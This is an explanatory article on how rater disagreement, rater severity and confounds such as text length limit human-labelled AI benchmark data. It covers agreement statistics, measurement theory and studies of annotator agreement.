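# How rater disagreement and confounds such as text length limit human-labelled evaluation data

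## What a benchmark built on human labels claims to measure

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring how well a model does them. In arithmetic, each problem has one right answer, so a program can check the model's work. Qualities such as the coherence of a summary or the harmfulness of a reply have no answer key, so benchmarks for them rely on people to read the material and record their judgements. Those judgements become the standard for scoring the model.

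A *rater* is a person who reads an *item* and gives it a *label*. An item may be one answer, a pair of answers or a critique of an argument. A label is a category, a score or a choice between two texts.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 13.0% scored models at least partly by human ratings, and 17.1% relied at least partly on a *judge model*, a language model that rates texts in place of a person. Human labels matter to more than that 13.0% of benchmarks, because developers usually check a judge model against human labels, and the answer key of an automatically scored benchmark can also consist of human labels.

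### How human labels enter the score

In the simplest arrangement, raters score what the model wrote. For SummEval, a benchmark for summaries of news articles, three experts and five crowd workers marked each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance (Haldar and Hockenmaier, *Rating Roulette*, 2025). A system's score is the average of the marks given to its summaries.

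In the other arrangement, the model does the judging and gets credit for matching the raters. In SummaC, another benchmark that Haldar and Hockenmaier use, models decide whether a summary is consistent with its source. One source article is about an all-white humpback whale travelling along Australia's east coast, but the summary reports that the whale was captured off the Western Isles. Human raters labelled the summary "inconsistent", so a model gets credit if it gives the same label.

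The same human labels can be used to rank chat models and to test a judge model. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Raters compare two models' conversations and say which was better, or call a tie. A judge model can then read the same conversations and have its verdicts checked against the raters' choices.

A high rating from people is evidence that they like a model's output, whereas a high match with their labels is evidence that the model can recognise what they like. When a benchmark scores models by this match, a model loses points for a correct answer if the human label is wrong, so label noise keeps even a perfect model's expected score below 100%.

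### Reliability and validity

Both claims need the labels to be reliable and valid. *Reliability* is the share of variation in the labels that would recur if other raters repeated the work. *Validity* is whether the labels track the quality that the benchmark names. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates reliability without validity with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are repeatable but wrong.

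*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), for example, tested 21 judge models and showed each pair of answers in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so it gave nearly the same verdicts on every run. But it chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge with no such preference. Swapping the answers exposed this bias, which repeating the runs alone would not have done.

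Whether validity requires reliability is less settled than textbooks suggest. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call reliability a prerequisite because, if raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the material. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that for judge models neither property bounds the other. Neither side holds that reliability is enough for validity. They may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. A single noisy label is a poor guide to an item, but the average of many can be a good one, provided the errors do not all lean the same way.

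### Agreement on categories

Most benchmark papers that examine their raters report some measure of *agreement*, meaning how often raters give the same item the same label. The simplest is percentage agreement, the number of items with matching labels divided by the total number of items. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Two raters who toss coins between "pass" and "fail" will agree on about half the items, and if they choose at random among three equally likely categories, they will agree on about a third. Chance agreement is higher when one category dominates, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if they haven't read the answers.

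Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa's numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and its denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. C, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum over all categories of one rater's rate of using the category times the other's.

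Suppose two raters pass or fail 100 answers. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing five of them. Each rater has then passed 90 answers and failed 10, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose that on a different set of 100 answers, they both pass 45, both fail 45, and disagree on the other 10 in the same way.

| Set of answers | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
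|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly passes | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Evenly balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

The raters disagree equally often in both sets, but kappa nearly halves. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat this behaviour as a defect. For the mostly-passes table, they calculate two alternative coefficients, Gwet's AC1 and Bangdiwala's B, and both are 0.88. An older coefficient, S, which is calculated as if chance would use every category equally, is 0.80 for both sets. A chance-corrected score therefore depends on what the statistician assumes about chance behaviour.

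The low kappa still reflects a real difference between the sets. In the mostly-passes set, at least one rater failed 15 answers, and both raters failed only 5 of them. In the balanced set, at least one rater failed 55 answers, and both failed 45. If the benchmark is meant to catch bad answers, the mostly-passes labels are much weaker evidence that the raters can recognise one, which the 90% agreement figure doesn't show. However, kappa does not justify a simple ranking of datasets with very different pass rates.

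Correcting for chance agreement also matters in practice. On RewardBench, a set of 2,981 answer pairs with the better answer in each labelled, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B matched 82.9% of the labels but had a kappa of 0.62, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% and had a kappa of 0.90. The gap between the two measures is widest for weaker judges because more of their matches are due to chance.

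Cohen's kappa has other restrictions. It handles two raters, and in its basic form it counts a 1 against a 2 as just as bad a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more raters. Krippendorff's alpha covers most of these cases at once. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

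Alpha works for any number of raters and tolerates missing labels, which makes it convenient for large projects where no rater reads every item. Its value depends on how one chooses to measure the distance between two labels, so two alphas computed from the same ratings can differ. For categories the distance is 0 or 1, while for numerical scores it is often the squared difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier, for instance, replaced SummEval's original distance, which assumed equal steps between marks, with one that uses only their order.

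### Agreement on scores

When labels are numbers, raters with similar opinions of the items can still give different scores, because some raters are more severe than others or use more of the scale. These habits are called a rater's *scale use*. Measures of agreement for numerical labels differ mainly in how much a mismatch in scale use lowers the result.

Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a more generous rater scores them 3, 4 and 5. They agree completely on which answer is best and by how much, but their percentage agreement is zero. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 1. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that such a correlation shows association but ignores any constant offset between the raters. Rank correlations, usually Spearman's or Kendall's, are also 1. They use only the order of the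 items, so they would stay at 1 even if the generous rater had given 3, 4 and 100.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes closest to the definition of reliability above. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain that the ICC has ten forms and that the choice of form can change the conclusion. The *consistency* form ignores a constant offset, so the two raters above get an ICC of 1. The *absolute agreement* form counts the offset as error, and the same six scores give 0.33. Both forms differ from Pearson correlation. If one rater gives 1, 3, 5 and another gives 2, 3, 4, their averages match and Pearson correlation is again 1, but the consistency ICC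 drops to 0.80 because the first rater's scores are more spread out.

The kind of rater agreement needed depends on how the ratings are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology study of ratings of photographs, notes that a constant difference between raters may do little harm if researchers only want the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but that a fixed cut-off score requires absolute agreement. A benchmark that counts every answer above 4 as acceptable therefore requires absolute agreement too. When a benchmark ranks models, a constant difference between raters cancels out only if the same raters score every model. Otherwise, a model whose answers happen to go to a severe rater will look worse than it is.

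An ICC can also be low because the items hardly differ. If all the answers are about equally good, even small rating errors make up most of the variation in scores. A shortage of failed answers lowered kappa in a similar way. Koo and Li advise at least 30 varied items and three raters for a reliability study.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

One way around severity is to stop asking for numbers. In a *pairwise comparison* the rater sees two texts and says which is better. That leaves a pile of wins and losses, and a benchmark needs a score for each model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

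P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A should win 75% of its comparisons with B. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, also give the form that statisticians usually work with, which replaces the strengths by their logarithms u and v:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(v − u))

Only the difference between u and v matters, so the scale has no natural zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French comparison site, sets the average rating at 1000. This choice doesn't change the order of the models or any predicted result.

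Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. We can then use a third model to compare two that raters never compared directly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 9:3:1, and A should beat C in 90% of comparisons.

That inference assumes that the competitors fit on a single scale of strength. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of strengths can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Ten models have 45 pairwise win rates, which Bradley–Terry describes with nine free parameters.

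The model in its standard form also does not account for who cast each vote. If A wins 60% of the votes, the fitted strengths are the same whether every voter leans slightly towards A or 60% of voters always prefer A and the rest never do. Telling these cases apart requires repeated votes from known people, which public data often lack. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data from Arena, a platform where people vote between two language models' responses, do not identify the voters, and that one person may have voted many times.

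### Confounds

Even when raters agree, their labels can mislead if they respond to something other than the quality they were asked to rate. A *confound* is a feature that varies with the label and could produce a score without that quality. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, a model can climb a ranking by writing more, even when the extra text adds nothing. If most of the strong essays in a collection are journal articles and most of the weak ones are forum posts, a judge model can match many of the labels by recognising the genre.

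Averaging labels from more raters reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a preference for length that the raters share, and that preference raises measured agreement. For the same reason, a close match between a judge model and human labels is weak evidence that the model judges quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that predictors that took no account of the quality in question reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public label sets.

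The task can also introduce confounds. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require a particular output format, which is itself hard for some models to produce. A low score may then reflect difficulty with the format rather than the subject.

### Why raters disagree

A low agreement figure does not show why the raters disagreed. They may have been careless, which James links to working conditions, because a flat payment per item rewards speed and long sessions without breaks tire people. Haste can also raise agreement, because hurried raters rely on the same superficial cues. The instructions may have been unclear, so that one rater took "helpful" to mean accurate and another took it to mean polite. The item itself may also be ambiguous, such as a remark that could be sarcastic.

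The remaining possibility is that the raters understood the item and the instructions but hold different views. James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label English-language hate speech. Better pay and clearer instructions would not remove such differences, and a majority vote would hide them. For subjective tasks, James advises reporting the distribution of labels as well as the level of agreement.

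Giving raters some of the same items again later is an inexpensive check for carelessness. A careless rater will often contradict the earlier label, while a rater with a settled view will mostly repeat it. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no repeat labels from human raters in existing benchmarks.

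## What measurement theory says about noisy and confounded labels

Psychologists worked out the arithmetic of noisy measurement in the early twentieth century, mostly for mental tests, and most of it carries over to benchmark labels. It starts from a simple equation for the score that a rater gives an item:

label = quality + error

Quality is how good the item is on what the benchmark is meant to measure, and error is everything else that affected the rater's score. In the simplest model, errors average zero, are unrelated to quality, and are independent across raters. Real raters violate all of these assumptions, but the effect of each violation is easiest to see by comparison with the simple case.

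### Random error and the ceiling

When two quantities are independent, their variances add. The variance of the labels is therefore the variance of quality plus the variance of error, and reliability is the share that comes from quality:

reliability = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error both have variance 1, reliability is 0.5.

Nobody can observe quality directly, but two raters are enough to estimate reliability. Their errors are independent, so their labels covary only because both depend on quality. The covariance is therefore Var(quality), and dividing it by the variance of one rater's labels gives the formula above. So the correlation between two equally noisy raters estimates the reliability of either one.

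A label's correlation with quality itself is higher than its correlation with a second label, because only one of the two measures is noisy. It equals the square root of reliability. If a benchmark scores models by their correlation with the labels, this is the highest score a model can be expected to reach. With a reliability of 0.5, a model that predicted the exact quality of every item would have an expected correlation of only 0.71.

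The ceiling is higher than the correlation between raters, so a model can agree with one human rater better than a second human does and still be far from perfect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), language models scored student essays, some of which two trained people had already marked. On one set of essays, the best model's scores correlated at 0.69 with one human rater's, while the two humans' scores correlated at 0.62. If 0.62 is the reliability, the ceiling is about 0.79.

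For a model that is less than perfect, Spearman's attenuation formula gives the correlation to expect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the benchmark uses the model's scores unchanged, their reliability is 1 and only the labels' unreliability lowers the observed correlation. A judge model whose true correlation with quality is 0.90 will then correlate at 0.90 × 0.71 = 0.64 with single-rater labels. Adding items does not raise this correlation, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* already pointed out. Labelling ten thousand items once each only makes the estimate of 0.64 more precise.

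The formula also works in reverse, so dividing 0.64 by 0.71 recovers the 0.90. In practice this correction is imprecise, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies the uncertainty. A simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* used realistic values from psychology experiments and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also requires that the errors in the two sets of scores be unrelated. If a judge model and the human raters make the same mistakes, the observed correlation can be too high rather than too low. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* analyzes this case.

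### Averaging several raters

Averaging keeps quality and shrinks error, since the average of k independent errors has 1/k of the variance of one. For k raters who each have reliability r, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies it to raters with a reliability of 0.5 and a judge model whose true correlation with quality is 0.90.

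| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Correlation the judge shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The judge is the same in every row. A correlation of 0.64 on one benchmark and 0.78 on another may therefore describe equally good judges, so comparing them makes little sense without the ceilings. The benefit of adding raters also falls quickly. Going from one rater to three raises the ceiling by 0.16, and going from three to nine raises it by 0.08. If raters are noisier, with a single-rater reliability of 0.2, it takes 36 of them for the average rating to reach a reliability of 0.90.

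The Spearman–Brown formula treats raters as interchangeable, which they may not be. Suppose a careful rater has a reliability of 0.8 and a careless one 0.2. If quality has variance 1, their errors have variances of 0.25 and 4, and the plain average of their labels has a reliability of 0.48, much lower than the careful rater's alone.

### Severity and spread

Raters also differ in scale use, which the basic equation leaves out. Describing it takes two more numbers per rater, a shift for severity and a multiplier for spread:

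label = shift + spread × (quality + error)

A severe rater's scores are shifted down, and the scores of a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale have a small spread. Neither difference affects Pearson correlation, because it subtracts each rater's average and divides by their standard deviation.

Absolute agreement does depend on the raters' shifts. If two raters both have a spread of 1, the average squared gap between their labels is the sum of their error variances plus the square of the difference between their shifts. Suppose quality, error and severity across raters each have variance 1. One label then has a reliability of 1/2 for ranking items scored by the same rater, but only 1/3 for measuring an item's absolute quality.

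Choosing a judge model by its correlation with human scores can miss large differences in severity. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most severe judge averaged 219 points less than the most lenient, yet all twelve had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores of one of the severe judges.

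Trained people can be far more uniform than judge models in how severely they score. On the English essays in the same study, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the most and least severe judge models differed by 15–33%. But exam markers are not typical of the people who label AI data. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) points out that AI developers often hire crowd workers or temporary experts, who may have less training and work in smaller pools, so a few unusual raters can affect the result.

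A modest difference between raters' average scores can greatly lower an agreement coefficient. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals and peer feedback, one group of raters scored a criterion about 0.3 points lower on average than another group. Krippendorff's alpha was near zero, although most disagreements were between neighbouring marks.

Differences in rater severity can reverse a ranking of models when raters are assigned unevenly. Suppose model B's answers are truly worth 3.7 on average and model A's 3.5, and that one of two raters scores accurately while the other scores everything a point too low. If the severe rater reads 80% of B's answers and 20% of A's, B's average falls to 2.9 and A's to 3.3. Model A then ranks 0.4 points ahead even though its answers are worse, and collecting more answers in the same way makes this wrong result look more certain.

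Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about judge models in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They simulated rankings of 30 models under six ways of scheduling the comparisons. Under the unbalanced schedules, plain averages and win rates stopped improving as data was added. Even with the most data tested, they performed well below a statistical model that included judge effects.

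### Separating the rater from the item

The quickest way to correct for differences between raters is to standardise their scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in the average and spread of raters' scores if the raters read comparable sets of items. If they did not, it also removes real differences between the sets.

Suppose two raters are equally severe and model A's answers are one point better than model B's. If one rater reads only A's answers and the other only B's, subtracting each rater's average from their scores gives both models an average of zero. If the first rater reads 80% of A's answers and 20% of B's, and the second reads the rest, the one-point gap shrinks to 0.64. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation can also magnify error, because the scores of a rater whose items are all about equally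 good vary mainly through error. You also cannot tell from standardised scores that every answer was bad, because each rater's average is set to zero.

In the 80/20 case the true gap is still there in the data, since each rater separately scored A's answers one point above B's. An analysis that estimates quality and severity together can recover it. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, does this for scores on a rating scale:

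log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives the score k. Each criterion has its own difficulty, since a 4 for accuracy may be harder to earn than a 4 for fluency. The threshold is how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k, and it can differ from one pair of scores to the next. If the right-hand side equals 1 for some rater, that rater is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the one below it. A rater who is one unit more severe is equally likely to give either score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also gave each rater separate thresholds, which captures how widely the rater's scores are spread. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale has widely spaced thresholds.

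The method needs raters to have items in common or be linked in some other way. Without such a link between two groups of raters, a low average from one group could be due to harsh raters or poor answers, and no calculation can distinguish the two.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI study. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and there are reasons for caution. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so severity should have largely cancelled out in the raw averages. The researchers also had to fit the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a joint model, and estimates from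 separate fits cannot be compared without a common anchor.

The Rasch approach is perhaps more useful for finding faults in a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments to measure hate speech. On a working scale, each step up should require more hatefulness than the last. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps were out of order, so a higher mark did not reliably mean more of the quality. Yet alpha for the violence question was 0.76, which would normally count as good agreement. Human raters had trouble with the genocide question too, and the dataset's creators had already cut its five answers to two.

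*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists several assumptions of standard versions of the model that may fail, including that a rater is equally severe towards everyone and that a rater's severity does not change over time. Sunkavalli tested whether severity was the same for weak and strong essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. If label = quality + error, some of that gap would appear even if severity were constant. Sorting essays by a noisy score puts more of those scored too low in the bottom group and more of those scored too high in the top, so a second score will on average be closer to the middle. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human's scores and compared the judges with the other human. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets,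 disappeared on one and reversed on another. Where it holds, subtracting a single number per rater does not fully correct for differences in severity.

Generalizability theory is for planning how to collect labels rather than for correcting individual scores. It divides the variance of the labels into components and uses them to predict how reliable a different design would be. On the Brazilian essays, about 60% of the variance came from differences between essays, 17% from differences in the judges' severity, 15% from judges disagreeing about particular essays or topics, and 8% from the same judge scoring an essay differently on repeated runs. Those components imply the following reliabilities.

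| Design | For ranking essays | For absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three runs | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Three judges, one run each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Asking the same judge again barely helps, because the judge's severity and particular tastes affect every rating. These figures describe how consistent the scores would be with other judges from the same pool, not whether the judges are right.

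When a benchmark ranks models instead of essays, its questions are another source of error. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the reliability of such a ranking, for q questions and r raters who all score every answer, as

G = Var(model) / (Var(model) + Var(model × question)/q + Var(model × rater)/r + Var(rest)/(q × r))

The model × rater term covers raters who favour a particular model's style. If the four variances are 1, 10, 0.4 and 20, G is 0.71 with 100 questions and two raters. Doubling the questions raises it to 0.77, and doubling the raters instead raises it to 0.80. With two raters, adding questions cannot raise G above 0.83.

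### A shared taste for length

So far the raters' errors have been independent. Now suppose that they all like longer answers, to the same degree:

label = quality + taste for length + error

Suppose length is unrelated to quality and all three terms have variance 1. Two raters' labels then share two of their three units of variance, so their correlation is 2/3. Each label's correlation with quality is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

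| | No taste for length | Shared taste for length |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of one label with quality | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Correlation of a very large average with quality | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Here, the raters' shared preference about answer length has raised agreement but lowered validity, which reaches at most 0.71 even in an average of very many ratings. The preference survives averaging only because the raters share it. If half of them preferred long answers and half preferred short ones, their preferences would lower agreement but cancel out in a large average.

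A benchmark built on these labels would rank a judge model that shares the raters' length bias far above one that scored quality perfectly. The perfect judge's scores would correlate 0.58 with single labels, the same as a program that only measured length. A judge that weighted quality and length equally, as the raters do, would reach 0.82, the ceiling implied by the inter-rater correlation of 0.67.

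In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) had three language models score quotations from cognitive science papers on a 100-point scale divided into seven bands, and repeatedly rewrote the instructions to improve reliability. One version reached 0.81 on their combined reliability measure, but 99% of the scores sat at the exact midpoint of a band, so the models agreed partly because they left most of the scale unused. Earlier instructions had also told the models which band to expect most often, and removing that hint lowered the measure by about 0.04. The version they finally accepted scored 0.76. Because both problems had raised the reliability figure, an expert had to find them by inspecting sample classifications and checking the instructions for hints.

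### Holding length constant

If the lengths of the texts are on record, partial correlation offers a check. It is the correlation between two things after removing from each whatever a straight line on length can predict. For a judge model J, labels H and length L:

partial correlation = (r(J,H) − r(J,L) × r(H,L)) / √((1 − r(J,L)²) × (1 − r(H,L)²))

Suppose two judge models both correlate 0.6 with the labels, and the labels correlate 0.5 with text length. The first judge correlates 0.8 with length, so its partial correlation with the labels, controlling for length, is (0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.36 × 0.75), or about 0.38. The second has no correlation with length, so its partial correlation is 0.6 / √0.75, or about 0.69. The judges have the same raw correlation with the labels, but much of the first judge's could come from length alone.

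The calculation shows only that a bias toward length is possible, because length may be related to quality for good reasons. For example, a complete proof is longer than one that skips steps. Suppose that raters have no preference for length, but that length equals quality plus an unrelated part with variance 1. The labels again correlate 0.5 with length. A judge that knows quality exactly now correlates 0.71 with the labels, but its partial correlation is only 0.58, because holding length constant removes some of the variation in quality that the judge measured correctly. The correlations alone can't distinguish this case from a bias, but an experiment that changes length while keeping quality fixed can. Partial correlation also misses any nonlinear effect of length and any confound that nobody measured.

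*Too Late to Prune* (2026) shows that two panels of raters can give correlated scores and still disagree about an experiment's result. Student teams had an AI assistant either while they searched for ideas or later, while they chose among them. Human experts and a panel of ten language models then rated the proposals, and the two panels' scores correlated 0.61. The experts rated the early-access teams 0.59 standard deviations above the late-access teams, while the language models' ratings showed practically no difference. The experts marked teams down more heavily than the models did for each extra proposal, which explained part of the disagreement. Controlling for the number of proposals reduced it only from 0.66 to 0.55 standard deviations, so most of it had another source.

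### Patterned and random disagreement

Computational linguists long treated a kappa of 0.8 as a sign that labels were good enough, and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, argued that no such threshold can work, because disagreement is harmful when it has a pattern that a model can learn, and the same kappa can occur with or without such a pattern.

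They tested this on artificial data with known true labels. Each of the 3,000 items had one feature that predicted which of five labels was true. They corrupted the labels as a human rater might, trained a neural network on 2,000 items with the corrupted labels, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each test against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and again against the true ones. They repeated this for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label, and for 200 levels of corruption covering kappas from 0 to 1.

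When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it had learned the real relationship and its correct predictions counted as errors wherever the test label was wrong. This is another example of attenuation, which makes a model look worse than it is.

When the simulated rater instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its measured accuracy above its true accuracy. If the feature predicted the true label very strongly, this inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55. If the relationship was moderate or strong, it appeared at kappas that the field considered tolerable, and if the relationship was weak, it could appear above 0.8. Learning the raters' habits can therefore raise a model's measured accuracy more when the quality being labelled is harder to predict.

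The simulation uses a single feature and one type of pattern at a time, and its turning points would differ on other data, but the argument does not depend on them. Suppose 10 labels in 100 are wrong. If the errors are random, a perfect judge has an expected score of 90%, and no other judge can do better except by luck. If the ten are all correct answers that raters marked wrong for being short, a judge with the same bias scores 100%.

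Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. An association means that the disagreement has a pattern, though finding none does not prove that it is random. The test has to account for the exclusion of items with matching labels. It is useless when the only categories are pass and fail, because one rater's label then always determines the other's. In that case, it is better to count how many of the disputed items each rater passed. If one rater passed nine out of ten, the raters differ in severity.

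### When there is no single true quality

Everything above is based on the assumption that each item has one true quality, which raters see imperfectly. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematical proof but may not be for offensiveness, humour or helpfulness.

Suppose the raters form two equal camps, one that values brevity in an answer and one that values detail. The raters make no errors, and the two camps' opinions of an answer are unrelated. Raters from the same camp then correlate 1 and raters from different camps 0, so the average over many pairs is about 0.5. According to the equation, half the variance is error, and averaging more raters will bring the labels closer to the truth. The average does become highly reliable, but it correlates only 0.71 with either camp's opinion, however many raters are added. The benchmark would therefore give its best score to a model that matched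 this average, which is no rater's opinion, and a lower score to a model that perfectly matched one camp.

A statistician can instead group raters who judge similarly. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this for labels of racist text. It gives each text a separate score for each group, which measures the severity of racism as that group understands it. The method needs many labels from each rater and a record of who gave each one, so it cannot work on a dataset that stores three anonymous labels per item.

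The equation also suits scores better than categories. If an answer deserves a pass, an error can only turn it into a fail, so errors don't average zero and they depend on the answer's quality. The square root of reliability is a ceiling for correlations, not for percentage accuracy.

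## Studies in which several people label the same items

Researchers usually measure reliability by having several people label the same items without seeing each other's answers. Recent datasets of this kind cover chat, medicine, hate speech and political texts. The share of items without a unanimous label ranges from 13% to about 75% across these datasets.

### How often raters agree

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a benchmark of conversations by professional script writers on everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. The researchers hid the next turn of a conversation and had a language model write one instead. Five raters then saw the conversation so far and both versions of the next turn, without knowing which was the model's. They judged how closely the two turns matched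 in content (on five levels) and style (on three), and whether the model's turn was a reasonable way to continue (yes or no). The researchers collected 30,715 sets of five labels. The mean Cohen's kappa between raters was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

Raters agreed most on two kinds of turn the researchers had added as checks, a random reply and a rewording of the writer's own turn. These are easy to judge, so a dataset's average agreement depends partly on how many such items it contains.

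Physicians disagree less often, at least on narrower questions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, a physician reads a model's reply and decides whether it meets one written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 such cases, nearly all judged by two physicians from a pool of 186. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on criteria about seeking more context (30.0%).

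The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but 77% of their decisions were passes. Two physicians who passed replies at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa for the whole set is therefore roughly 0.36, close to UPHELD's 0.33, although the two tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians apply the same criteria to 5,750 model replies. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly attending physicians. The groups' agreement was substantial but uneven, and the developers use it as the reference point for a judge model. The judge's Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" decisions, was 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other, so its apparent quality depends somewhat on which physicians supply the labels.

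In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) examined three hate speech datasets with three raters per post. The raters were unanimous on 87% of posts in a Spanish dataset and on 69% and 70% in two English ones, and mean pairwise kappas ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. These figures probably overstate the raters' agreement, because the researchers had merged "offensive" with "not hate" in one English dataset and removed every post that any rater marked "unclear" from the other.

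Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment for sexism. All three gave the same label to 65.9% of comments, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.53.

Agreement can vary just as widely when the raters stay the same. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies. The three labelled 100 texts per task themselves, following written instructions and without discussing difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where two raters agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Because the same three people did both tasks, the difference must come mostly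 from the concepts, the texts and the instructions. The range also partly reflects how rare some labels were. For commercial issues, alpha was only 0.37 although pairwise agreement was 90%.

| Study | Material | Raters per item | Items with full agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subasic and colleagues | Conversation turns | 5 | About 25% | Kappa 0.33 |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | Health replies | Usually 2 | 77.5% | Kappa roughly 0.36 |
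| Piot and colleagues | Hate speech, three datasets | 3 | 69–87% | Kappa 0.50–0.78 |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga | Sexism in Arabic comments | 3 | 66% | Kappa 0.53 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Political texts, 14 tasks | 3 | 72% | Alpha −0.02 to 0.87 |

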